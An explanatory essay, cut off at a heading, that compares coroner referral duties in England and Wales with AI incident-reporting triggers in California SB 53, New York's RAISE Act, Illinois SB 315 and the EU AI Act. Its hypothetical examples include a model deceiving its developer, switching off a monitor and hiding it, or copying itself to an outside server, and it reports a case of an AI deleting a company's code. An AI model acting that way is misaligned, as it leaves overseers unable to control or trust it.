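# Coroner referral rules as a model for mandatory AI incident reporting, and whether the triggers should be open-ended

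## How deaths and AI failures come to official notice

A coroner is an independent judicial officer who investigates certain deaths to establish who died, and how, when and where. Coroners in England and Wales rely on other people to tell them about those deaths, and the law lists the circumstances in which a doctor must do so. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have written a comparable duty for companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) to report certain kinds of failure to a public authority. In both fields, somebody has to decide in advance which events must be reported. This is difficult even for deaths, which are easy to recognise, and harder for AI because the people who study AI incidents do not yet agree on what an incident is.

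### The path of a death

Most deaths never reach a coroner. A doctor who attended the person during their lifetime certifies the cause, and a medical examiner, a senior doctor who had no part in the patient's care, checks it. The registrar, a local official, then enters the cause in the register of deaths. According to *An overview of the death certification reforms* (2024), a UK government guide, either a medical examiner or a coroner reviews every death. The registrar cannot register a death until one of them has supplied a cause.

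About a third of all deaths go to a coroner, according to the Coroners' Society's *FAQ's*. Doctors, medical examiners and the police make most of these referrals, though a relative can make one too. The coroner then makes preliminary inquiries and decides whether the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* requires an investigation. It does if the coroner has "reason to suspect" that the death was violent or unnatural, that its cause is unknown, or that the person died in custody or other state detention. If none of these applies, the case goes back to the doctors, who certify the cause as usual. Otherwise the coroner investigates, often with a post-mortem examination. The investigation can stop early if a natural cause becomes clear and the person did not die in detention. If it continues, it leads to an inquest, a fact-finding inquiry that coroners normally hold in public.

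The person who refers a death therefore does not have to work out what happened. A doctor can refer a death on suspicion, or because they don't know the cause, and leave the investigation to the coroner, who can order a post-mortem. A needless referral takes some of the coroner's time and may delay the funeral, but it does not commit anyone to a view of how the person died.

An unknown cause of death also gives coroners a way to take on cases that nobody can classify. Doctors and coroners sometimes pass a case back and forth because the coroner sees no duty to investigate and the doctor feels unable to certify the death. The Chief Coroner, the judge who heads the service, calls this "ping pong" in *Guidance No 47* and suggests that the coroner can open an investigation on the basis that the cause is unknown, then close it once the cause is clear.

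Registrars no longer have a duty to report deaths to the coroner, although older accounts say they do. *The Registration of Births and Deaths Regulations 1987* required them to report several kinds of death, including any death "the cause of which appears to be unknown". *The Registration of Births and Deaths (England and Wales) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* removed that duty from 9 September 2024. A registrar who doubts a certified cause now raises it with the medical examiner, who refers the case to the coroner where appropriate.

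### Incidents, near misses and flaws

The most widely borrowed definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental body that develops common policy standards. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set it out as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms:

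- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms is, in the OECD's vocabulary, an AI hazard.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares existing definitions and finds that they differ mainly on whether to include near misses. The OECD and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that volunteers help to fill, also accepts "near harm".

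Wei and Heim mention a case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code, which was an incident by any definition. If an engineer had spotted the command and cancelled it in time, it would have been a near miss. If the system could delete files without approval, that was a flaw, whether or not it ever deleted anything. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for reporting such problems, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of some policy, written or unwritten, about safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not involve actual harm or any intent to cause it.

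A duty to report near misses as well as injuries could plausibly bring in many times more reports than a duty to report injuries alone. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, and an estimate that near misses can occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. These figures come from medicine, and AI failures may not follow the same proportions.

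AI incidents are also harder to count than deaths, each of which is a single event. If the same model fails in the same way for thousands of customers, it is not obvious whether that is one incident or thousands. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsettled question.

### Who finds out

The developer of an AI system is the company that builds it (called the "provider" in EU law), and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. A bank that screens loan applications with a model it bought from a technology firm is a deployer. Each sees part of what goes wrong. The developer may have logs and automatic filters that flag odd behaviour, but know little about the consequences. The deployer sees the refused loans but may know almost nothing about the model. A user sees a single exchange. The victim may be someone who never used the system and does not know that it played any part. Outside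 researchers test systems deliberately and often find flaws before any incident occurs.

Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see all the signs of harm. Automatic monitoring does not catch everything either. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Reports of problems also often do not reach the authorities. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll about faulty consumer products, in which 81% of the consumers who reported a problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. When Longpre and colleagues talked to researchers who look for flaws in AI systems, many did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had channels for reporting them.

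The comparison between deaths and AI failures is weakest at the point of detection. Every death has to be registered, so a death without an accepted cause leaves an incomplete record that somebody has to resolve. AI failures have no equivalent step, so if nobody connects a harm with the AI system that caused it, no missing record prompts an official to investigate. However well a reporting duty is worded, people can only comply with it once they have noticed a problem.

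### Learning and accountability

Incident reports serve both learning and accountability. They help other people find out what went wrong and change their systems before it happens again, and they help hold whoever was responsible to corrective action or a penalty. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries and found that few schemes manage both, because the two aims call for conflicting designs. People report their own mistakes more readily when doing so has no bad consequences for them, but a regulator who wants to punish bad conduct needs names and the power to act on them.

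The best-known reporting system designed for learning is in aviation. Since 1975 American aviation workers have been able to send safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator may not use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. NASA has received more than two million reports. But the design does not automatically work in other industries. A similar scheme for American railways, also run by NASA, signed up only 23 of about 800 companies. For reporting meant to hold companies accountable, Wei and Heim cite research on American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Those laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful once they knew they would have to disclose breaches.

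*Mandatory reporting legislation in Canada improving systems for patient safety* adopts objectives under which patient safety law should support both learning and accountability, for individuals and for whole systems, rather than choose between them. These objectives are compatible with Wei and Heim's suggestion of separate channels for separate purposes. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University proposes a similar approach for AI, with mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting alongside an independent agency to uncover facts that nobody could discern when the report was made.

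The coroner system has features of both types. The doctor's duty to refer is compulsory, which is typical of systems built for accountability. But the 2009 Act forbids an inquest to word its conclusion so that it appears to decide civil liability, or the criminal liability of a named person. Coroners may also use what they discover to help prevent other deaths. A family that wants to pursue blame has to go to another court, though it can go there knowing what the inquest found. AI rules could similarly require reports to someone who investigates but cannot punish, which would somewhat resemble the agency CSET has in mind.

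### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is a circumstance that obliges a person or body, called the duty-holder, to report. Reporting rules use four main kinds of trigger, and a nursery's rules about when staff must phone a parent can illustrate all four.

- A *named outcome* is a result that the rule specifies. Staff must phone if a child breaks a bone, however it happened. Many rules add a harm threshold, the amount or kind of harm that must have occurred before a report is due.
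- A *named circumstance* is a situation that the rule specifies, whatever came of it. Staff must phone if a child gets out through the front gate, even if they find the child unhurt a minute later.
- An *unknown-cause trigger* applies because nobody can establish the cause. Staff must phone if a child is unwell and they cannot tell why.
- A *residual entry* comes after the named items and covers cases of the same concern that none of them names. Staff must phone about anything else that puts a child in similar danger.

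The unknown-cause trigger and the residual entry cover different cases. Suppose a child swallows a small magnet and the nursery's list does not mention magnets. Staff know what happened, and they should phone under the residual entry. If a child is limp and pale for no visible reason, staff cannot tell whether the case resembles anything on the list, and they should phone because they do not know the cause.

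Every case a doctor refers to a coroner is a death, so the doctors' list mainly names causes and circumstances. It also has an entry for unknown causes and a residual entry for deaths that seem unnatural in some other way. AI laws in the EU and California rely much more on named outcomes, such as death or serious injury.

A *closed list* sets out the only triggers for a report. A *general standard* states the duty as a test, such as "phone whenever a sensible parent would want to know", and any list that comes with it only gives examples. A list that ends in a catch-all entry lies somewhere between the two, since the named items show the duty-holder what kind of case the drafters had in mind and the last item calls for judgement. Wei and Heim describe a similar range of options for AI, from inviting reports of any possible problem to setting thresholds by outcome, system behaviour or breach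 of procedure. They think it unclear which would suit AI best, since a threshold should be low enough to catch new hazards but not so low that it produces more reports than the people reading them can handle.

The choice of trigger matters most at the start of an investigation, when little is known. Suppose a hospital introduces software to rank patients by urgency, and patients on one ward then do worse than expected for a month. The cause could be the software, short staffing or bad luck. If one of those patients dies and the doctor cannot determine the cause, the doctor must refer the death, whether or not they suspect the software. The hospital's position as deployer is less clear. Under a definition like the OECD's, the bad month is an AI incident only if the AI system led to the harm, which nobody knows yet. Staged reporting helps only in part. Sidhu and colleagues note that under the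 European Commission's reporting template, the first report gives a likely cause and the final report gives the definitive one. Somebody still has to decide that a first report is due. Anyone drafting such a duty must therefore decide what should oblige a person to report before the cause is known.

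## The circumstances in which a death must be referred to a coroner

In England and Wales, two lists have defined which deaths must be reported to a coroner before anyone has established the cause. Registrars had to report deaths on the first list from 1 January 1988 until 9 September 2024, and doctors have had to refer deaths on the second since 1 October 2019. During the almost five years when both applied, a registrar could still report a death that a doctor had failed to refer.

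### What registrars had to report

Under regulation 41 of *The Registration of Births and Deaths Regulations 1987*, a registrar who learned of a death had to report it to the coroner if any of six circumstances applied.

1. *No doctor had attended the person during their last illness.* This had nothing to do with suspicion. If a man ignored a cough for weeks and died of pneumonia without ever calling a doctor, the registrar had to report his death, because nobody was in a position to vouch for the cause.
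2. *There was no proper certificate, or the doctor who signed it had not seen the patient recently.* "Recently" meant either after death or within a fixed number of days before it, originally 14. The registrar could judge this from the certificate or from other information, such as a remark by the family.
3. *The cause appeared to be unknown.* This was an unknown-cause trigger, and it required no suspicion of wrongdoing either.
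4. *The registrar had reason to believe that the death was unnatural, or that violence, neglect or abortion had caused it, or that the circumstances were suspicious.* A drowning is not obviously violence or neglect, but it is unnatural, so this item covered it.
5. *The person appeared to have died during an operation or before recovering from an anaesthetic.* Only the timing mattered. If an artery burst on the operating table, the registrar had to report the death even if the surgeon had done everything right. If the patient woke up and died two days later because of a surgical mistake, this item did not apply, though the item on unnatural deaths might.
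6. *The death appeared, from a medical certificate, to be due to industrial disease or industrial poisoning.* The registrar did not have to ask what the dead person had done for a living.

The first three items concern gaps in the evidence, and an ordinary death could meet any of them. A similar AI rule would require a report whenever nobody competent had examined a failure, whatever its suspected cause.

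The word "unnatural" in the fourth item served as a catch-all for deaths that none of the more specific words described, although it wasn't at the end of the list, where drafters usually put one.

### Checking and waiting

Under *The Registration of Births and Deaths Regulations 1987*, if the registrar had reason to believe that somebody else had a duty to report a death, he also had to make sure that they had reported it, or report it himself.

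For most of regulation 41's existence, doctors had no statutory duty to report deaths to a coroner. *A new legal duty on doctors to report deaths to Coroners* (UK Inquest Law Blog, 2019) describes the 2019 rules as the first to create one, although judges had long recognised a duty on everyone "about the deceased" to report a death that required an inquest. Once doctors had their own list, the checking rule required registrars to follow up any death they had reason to believe fell under it, even if the death fell under nothing on the registrars' list.

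The other rule barred a registrar from registering a death that he had reported, or that he knew someone else had reported or had a duty to report. The bar applied even if the person with the duty had not reported the death. It lasted until the coroner sent either a certificate after an inquest or a notice that there would be no inquest, so a referral could not lapse unnoticed.

### What doctors must refer now

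*The Notification of Deaths Regulations 2019* apply to any registered doctor who learns of a death, whether or not they treated the person. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the list of circumstances requiring referral covers both the deaths that coroners have a duty to investigate and those that registrars then had a duty to report. A doctor need not refer a death if they reasonably believe that another doctor has already done so, but must still refer it if only the police or a relative has reported it.

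The government amended the list in 2024, so some wording in earlier copies no longer applies. The table paraphrases the version now in force. An "attending practitioner" is a doctor who attended the person at some time before their death.

| Item in regulation 3(1) | Circumstance | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The death was due to poisoning; a toxic substance; a medicine or drug; violence; trauma or injury; self-harm; neglect; a medical treatment or procedure; or an injury or disease from the person's own work | The doctor suspects it |
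| (b) | The death was unnatural in some way that (a) does not list | The doctor suspects it |
| (c) | The cause of death is unknown | An attending practitioner considers it unknown after taking reasonable steps to determine it |
| (d) | The person died in custody or other state detention | The doctor suspects it |
| (e) | There is no attending practitioner | The doctor reasonably believes it |
| (f) | There is an attending practitioner, but none is available within a reasonable time to sign a certificate | The doctor reasonably believes it |
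| (g) | Nobody knows who the dead person was | The doctor has taken reasonable steps to find out and cannot |

The causes named in (a) are broad, so officials have had to define their limits. The Ministry of Justice's *Guidance for registered medical practitioners on the Notification of Deaths Regulations* (2022) counts a fatal amount of table salt as poisoning, and includes a late or mistaken diagnosis under medical treatment if it led to or hastened the death. A disease caused by the person's work counts however long ago they left the job. But doctors should not refer a death from a long-standing disease caused by smoking or drinking. Nor should they refer the death of someone with dementia who stopped eating as the illness advanced, unless other people neglected them.

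The residual entry in (b) applies when a doctor suspects that a death was unnatural but none of the named causes fits. The Regulations do not define "unnatural", but the Ministry's guidance describes a death as typically unnatural if it did not result entirely from a natural disease running its course, "where nothing else is implicated". Its example is a person who washed a partner's asbestos-covered overalls and later died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. The item about work does not cover this death, because the job was the partner's. One could argue that a named cause does cover it because asbestos is a toxic substance, but the residual entry lets the doctor refer the death without settling that question.

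The unknown-cause trigger in (c) applies only to an attending practitioner, who must first try to work out the cause. The Ministry expects "a conscientious appraisal of the known facts", including suitable consultation with colleagues or a medical examiner. If the cause is still unknown after that, the practitioner must refer the death even if nothing about it seems suspicious.

Most of the other items need less judgement. A death in detention goes to the coroner whatever caused it, and the guidance includes prisoners who died in an outside hospital or after escaping. Items (e) and (f) cover deaths that may be natural but that no doctor is available to certify. If the coroner sees no need to investigate one of these, *The Medical Certificate of Cause of Death Regulations 2024* require the coroner to pass it to a medical examiner, who can certify it.

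The doctor must notify the coroner "as soon as is reasonably practicable", normally in writing, and state which of the listed circumstances apply. The Regulations set no deadline in hours or days. The doctor only has to provide information they already have, so missing details are no reason to delay a referral. If a death is clearly unnatural, the guidance suggests that notifying the coroner straight away may be better than investigating the cause first.

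### How sure the doctor must be, and how much a cause must contribute

The registrars' list mostly used the word "appears", but for unnatural and violent deaths the registrar needed "reason to believe" that the death belonged in that group. Doctors only have to suspect that a death meets a ground for referral. *When to notify deaths to the coroner*, an article on the legal website Mondaq, predicts that courts will treat this as a low threshold. On an ordinary reading, a doctor can suspect that a drug contributed to a death while thinking that it probably didn't.

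The doctor's test is no stricter than the "reason to suspect" that obliges a coroner to investigate. This makes sense, because a strict test for referral would keep cases from the coroner, whose job is to investigate them. The registrar's test was stricter, so on the wording alone, a registrar who had grounds to suspect but not to believe could properly leave a death unreported under that item, even though the coroner would have had to investigate it if anyone had referred it.

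The Regulations require a referral on suspicion, but the Ministry's guidance sometimes departs from their wording. One passage uses the phrase "reasonable cause to suspect", which adds a requirement that the suspicion have some basis. On deaths after medical treatment, the guidance goes further and advises doctors to refer a death only if they believe that the procedure caused it. The Regulations are the law, and a doctor who followed that advice literally could fail to refer a death that the Regulations cover.

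According to the guidance, a death was "due to" a listed cause if that cause contributed to it "more than minimally, negligibly or trivially", even if it was not the main cause. The Ministry of Justice's *Guidance for registered medical practitioners on the Notification of Deaths Regulations 2019* (2019) used the same words when the list was new. Together, the two tests cover a great many deaths. For example, a doctor who suspects that an injury played a small but more than trivial part in a death from heart disease must refer it.

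The Ministry has since revised its guidance again to reflect the 2024 amendments, according to the government's page for the *Notification of Deaths Regulations 2019 guidance*. Those amendments did not change the items on named causes and unnatural deaths.

### How the lists have changed

The best-known change to the registrars' list was a 2021 amendment to the limit on how long before death a doctor could have last seen the patient, which rose from the original 14 days to 28. Suppose that a woman's doctor last saw her 20 days before she died, then signed the certificate without seeing the body. The registrar would have had to report her death under the original rule, but not on that ground under the amended one. The limit was a rough measure of whether the doctor knew enough about the patient's condition to be trusted on the cause of death, and lawmakers could change it without changing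 their view of which deaths were worrying.

During the coronavirus pandemic, emergency legislation allowed a recent sighting by any doctor to count, not only one by the doctor who signed the certificate. The provision took effect on 26 March 2020 and expired two years later. The doctors' list also had a modified version for the emergency, with its own guidance, the Ministry of Justice's *Revised guidance for registered medical practitioners on the Notification of Deaths Regulations* (2020).

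*The Registration of Births and Deaths (England and Wales) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* went much further on 9 September 2024, removing the registrars' duty to report, the checking rule and the bar on registration. Registrars must still wait before they register a death, but for a cause from a medical examiner or a coroner rather than the answer to their own referral.

Removing the registrars' duty weakened the checks on deaths abroad. When a body is brought back to England or Wales, the rules on medical certificates do not apply, and registrars no longer check whether the cause of death should be reported to the coroner. The Chief Coroner therefore advises that someone should always inform the coroner of such a death, even if it appears natural. This guidance partly replaces regulation 41 for these deaths.

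The changes to the doctors' list were smaller. The *Cremation, Coroners and Notification of Deaths (England and Wales) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* reworded the items on unknown causes and on missing or unavailable doctors, and left the other four alone. The Chief Coroner describes the circumstances for referral as "substantially the same" as before. That is fair, but the new definition of an attending practitioner is broader. A doctor can now certify a death if they attended the patient at any time in the patient's life, not only during the last illness. More doctors can therefore certify a death, and more of them must refer it if they cannot tell what caused it.

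*The Medical Certificate of Cause of Death Regulations 2024* also require doctors to refer deaths of unknown cause. An attending practitioner must review the patient's records and any other relevant information, then either sign a certificate or refer the death to the coroner. A medical examiner who cannot confirm the practitioner's stated cause must also refer the death. A referral under these rules satisfies the 2019 Regulations, so doctors do not have to notify the coroner twice.

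### Three invented deaths

Particular cases make the differences easier to see. Each death below is checked first against the doctors' current list and then against the registrars' list as it stood just before its removal.

A woman of 81 falls from a stepladder while changing a light bulb and breaks her hip. Surgeons repair it, but she spends three weeks in bed, develops pneumonia and dies. Pneumonia is a natural disease, and a doctor could certify it as the immediate cause. However, the doctor suspects that she would not have caught it if she had been out of bed. The injury therefore made more than a trivial contribution to her death, and the doctor must refer the death under "trauma or injury". This duty applies even though the fall happened at home, nobody was to blame and three weeks had passed.

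The registrar might not have reported this death. The woman had recovered from the anaesthetic, a doctor had seen her in the days before she died, and the cause appeared to be known, so only the item on unnatural deaths could apply. The registrar would have had no reason to believe the death was unnatural if the certificate gave only pneumonia, without the broken hip, and her daughter didn't mention the fall from the stepladder.

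A man of 52 chokes on a piece of steak in a restaurant. An ambulance takes him to hospital, where a doctor clears his airway but cannot revive him. The doctor knows the cause of death, so the unknown-cause trigger does not apply. There was no poison or drug, no violence, no self-harm and no neglect, and he was not at work. The doctor may be unsure whether a blocked airway is an "injury", but must refer the death either way, because the residual entry covers unnatural deaths and the man did not die of a natural disease running its course.

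The registrar would have reached the same result more directly. If the certificate gave choking as the cause, he had reason to believe that the death was unnatural, and his list explicitly included unnatural deaths.

A woman of 34 goes to bed well and dies during the night. Her GP last saw her two months earlier, for a sprained wrist. The GP goes through her records and talks to a colleague but still has no idea why she died. Nothing suggests drugs, injury or self-harm, so the GP does not suspect an unnatural death. The GP must still refer the death to the coroner, because the GP is an attending practitioner who has taken reasonable steps to determine the cause and considers it unknown.

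Her death would also have reached the coroner before the 2024 reform, but by a different route. A consultation about a wrist was probably not attendance in her last illness, so under the older wording the GP could not have certified the death. A doctor who knew of it would have had to refer it on the ground that there was no attending doctor. The registrar would have had at least two grounds to report it, the missing certificate and the apparently unknown cause. If the coroner's post-mortem then found an undiagnosed heart condition, the death would prove to be natural, but the GP would still have been right to refer it.

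### Why the list is neither closed nor a general standard

A closed list of only the nine named causes would have required a referral for the fall but probably not for the other two deaths. The doctor in the restaurant case could have tried to argue that "injury" covered the death. The GP did not suspect any particular cause, so they could not have argued that one on the list applied.

The list of deaths that doctors must refer to a coroner is open-ended. UK Inquest Law Blog calls the named causes a "non-exhaustive list", and RWK Goodman's *A look at the Notification of Deaths Regulations 2019* (2019) calls the catch-all entry an "umbrella provision". The firm notes that an earlier list by the Chief Coroner named abortion and suicide, which the Regulations do not, but it thinks doctors must still refer such deaths, either under another named item or under the umbrella provision.

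Doctors must refer every unnatural death, but the list still names nine kinds. One reason is that the named causes apply without any finding that the death was unnatural, so they are more than examples of a general standard. Suppose a patient dies from a recognised complication of a necessary operation that went well. Two doctors might disagree about whether the death was unnatural, but they would have to refer it either way, because the list includes deaths due to medical treatment. The same goes for neglect, which the Ministry's guidance applies to some deaths from natural disease. A death in prison also goes to the coroner, even if everyone accepts that the prisoner died of cancer.

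A general standard would also cover more deaths than the list in the 2019 Regulations. Rheinberg (2009), then the coroner for Cheshire, came close to such a standard in a local guide, advising doctors that if they had cause to wonder whether to report a death, "the answer is likely to be yes". A doctor's unease is almost enough by itself under that advice, whereas the Regulations require it to be about something on the list. If a man of 88 dies at home of well-documented heart failure, as his doctor expected, the Regulations do not require the doctor to refer the death merely because the family is upset or the case feels unusual.

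Which deaths the list covers depends heavily on the word "unnatural", which doctors and coroners have not always understood in the same way. RWK Goodman reports that a third of respondents to a 2016 government consultation thought there was too little shared understanding of the term and wanted a clearer definition. The Regulations did not provide one, though the nine named causes give doctors a fair idea of what it covers. A doctor who cannot explain a death does not have to decide whether it was natural, because an unknown cause is itself a trigger for referral.

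## What triggers a mandatory AI incident report under present laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act adds two reporting duties, one for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and one for the largest general-purpose models. These five duties have only two lists of triggers between them, because the three American laws define a reportable event in the same words and the two European duties share a definition.

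### The four categories in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that trains or starts training one is a "frontier developer" and must report any "critical safety incident" involving the model. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of event as critical safety incidents.

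1. *Interference with the weights that leads to injury.* Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Somebody must have accessed, changed or copied them without permission, and death or bodily injury must have resulted.
2. *Harm from a catastrophic risk.* A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
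3. *Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.* The statute does not define loss of control.
4. *Deception of the developer.* The model must have used deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only deception is reportable before anyone has suffered harm. If thieves copy a model's weights and sell them abroad, the developer has no duty to report the theft until somebody is injured. If a model copies itself to an outside server and engineers shut it down an hour later, the developer has arguably lost control of it, but the escape is not reportable on that ground because nobody was injured. It could still be reportable as deception if the model hid what it was doing and the developer judged that the episode demonstrated the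 required increase in risk.

The category on catastrophic harm leaves unclear whether the toll must pass 50 people before harm is reportable. The figure of 50 is part of the definition of the risk, while the reportable event is harm that results when the risk materialises. Suppose a model helps someone release a pathogen that could have killed hundreds, and it kills 12. One could argue that those deaths are harm from a catastrophic risk, or that the risk has not materialised until the toll passes 50.

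### Two definitions in one statute

Summaries of SB 53 differ on which harms count when someone steals a model's weights. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide, quotes the category as theft resulting in "death, bodily injury," with a comma where one would expect "or". A California State Assembly committee analysis has "death or bodily injury".

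This is probably because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident twice. The definition in the Business and Professions Code governs reports and, for stolen weights, requires death or bodily injury. The Labor Code definition, which Goodwin's comma fits, is part of the whistleblower protections. It adds "damage to, or loss of, property" and applies to a broader class of models than the frontier ones.

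For example, if criminals use stolen weights to empty bank accounts and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft under the weights category. The broader definition only helps identify which employees the whistleblower rules protect, namely those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

A developer in California must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Amending the report later is optional.

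Members of the public can report through the same channel. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review others. All these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish an anonymised annual summary.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report, but the state can seek a civil penalty only from large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A well-funded start-up that has trained a frontier model but has little revenue therefore faces no penalty under SB 53 if it fails to report.

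New York and Illinois have copied California's definition of a reportable incident. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both repeat its four categories, including the requirement that stolen weights result in death or bodily injury. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and describes the act as modelled in significant part on the other two. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere.

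Both newer laws keep California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger, its public reporting channel and its exemption of small developers from penalties. They differ from California's law mainly in their other reporting deadlines and their fines.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
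| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

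The event that starts a reporting deadline may matter more than the deadline's length. Suppose an engineer finds evidence in logs on a Monday that a model switched off a monitor and concealed it. By Thursday her team is fairly sure the concealment was deliberate. Three weeks later, a formal assessment concludes that the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only when the assessment was complete, and then had another 15 days to report it. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the part of the RAISE Act that sets the deadline, the 72 hours start once the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The state could argue that this happened on Thursday, although the developer might reply that it did not yet have a view about the level of risk.

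"Reasonable belief" is close to the "reason to believe" that registrars needed before they reported an unnatural death. Doctors need only suspect such a death, which is a lower threshold than developers have in any of the three states.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argues that mandated transparency is a good place to start because prescriptive rules cannot keep pace with AI. However, the reporting triggers are themselves fairly prescriptive, and California has made little provision for updating them. SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois call for annual reports with recommended changes to any part of their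 laws, beginning in 2028 and 2029 respectively.

Unlike a referral to the coroner, an incident report in these states does not automatically lead to an inquiry. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

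*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American and international approaches to frontier AI and finds that governments still disagree on key definitions and scope. For example, the European definition of a reportable incident has almost nothing in common with the American one.

Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system is a "serious incident" if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

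- someone's death, or serious harm to their health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough, whatever the system was doing at the time. In these respects the definition is much broader than California's, but it is also vaguer. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that companies have criticised the definition because the Act leaves many of its terms undefined or describes them loosely. For example, three of the four results include the word "serious", and a provider has to decide how badly someone must be hurt before the harm to their health is serious.

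The duty to report under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act is narrower than the definition because it binds only providers of "high-risk" systems. These are systems for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and operating critical infrastructure, and certain safety components of products. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where the incident occurred.

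The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". There are also outer limits, which run from the day the provider (or in some cases the deployer) becomes aware of the incident:

- 15 days in an ordinary case;
- 10 days if someone has died;
- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement" of EU law that protects individuals.

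A provider can file an incomplete report first and complete it later.

The phrase "reasonable likelihood" means a provider may have to report before it is certain of the cause. Suppose an employer notices that its screening software has rejected almost every applicant over 50 for a month. If the provider's first look suggests the software probably used age against them, the provider must report at once, even though a fuller investigation might find that it didn't. If the first look is inconclusive, it is less clear whether the provider has to report yet. The 15 days start when the provider becomes aware of "the serious incident", and an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider that has found no likely link can therefore argue that it is not aware of a serious incident and that its 15 days have not begun.

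The threshold is lower for deaths, which the provider must report as soon as it "suspects" a causal relationship with the system. Of the five duties, this comes closest to the test for doctors in England and Wales, but a doctor's suspicion is about how the patient died, whereas a provider has to suspect that its own product contributed to the death.

Some serious incidents fall outside Article 73 because another law already covers them. If a high-risk system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, the AI Act requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights. A patient's death would fall under the rules on medical devices. The same limit applies to some other providers that already have equivalent reporting duties.

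Article 73 also covers part of what LaRoche finds missing in the American laws. After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

The Act as adopted set Article 73 to apply from 2 August 2026. That date may no longer hold, because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, concerns the timetable for high-risk systems. The Commission was due to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but in October 2025 DLA Piper still described it as a proposed approach. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* says the draft guidance does not cover general-purpose models.

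### The separate duty for general-purpose models

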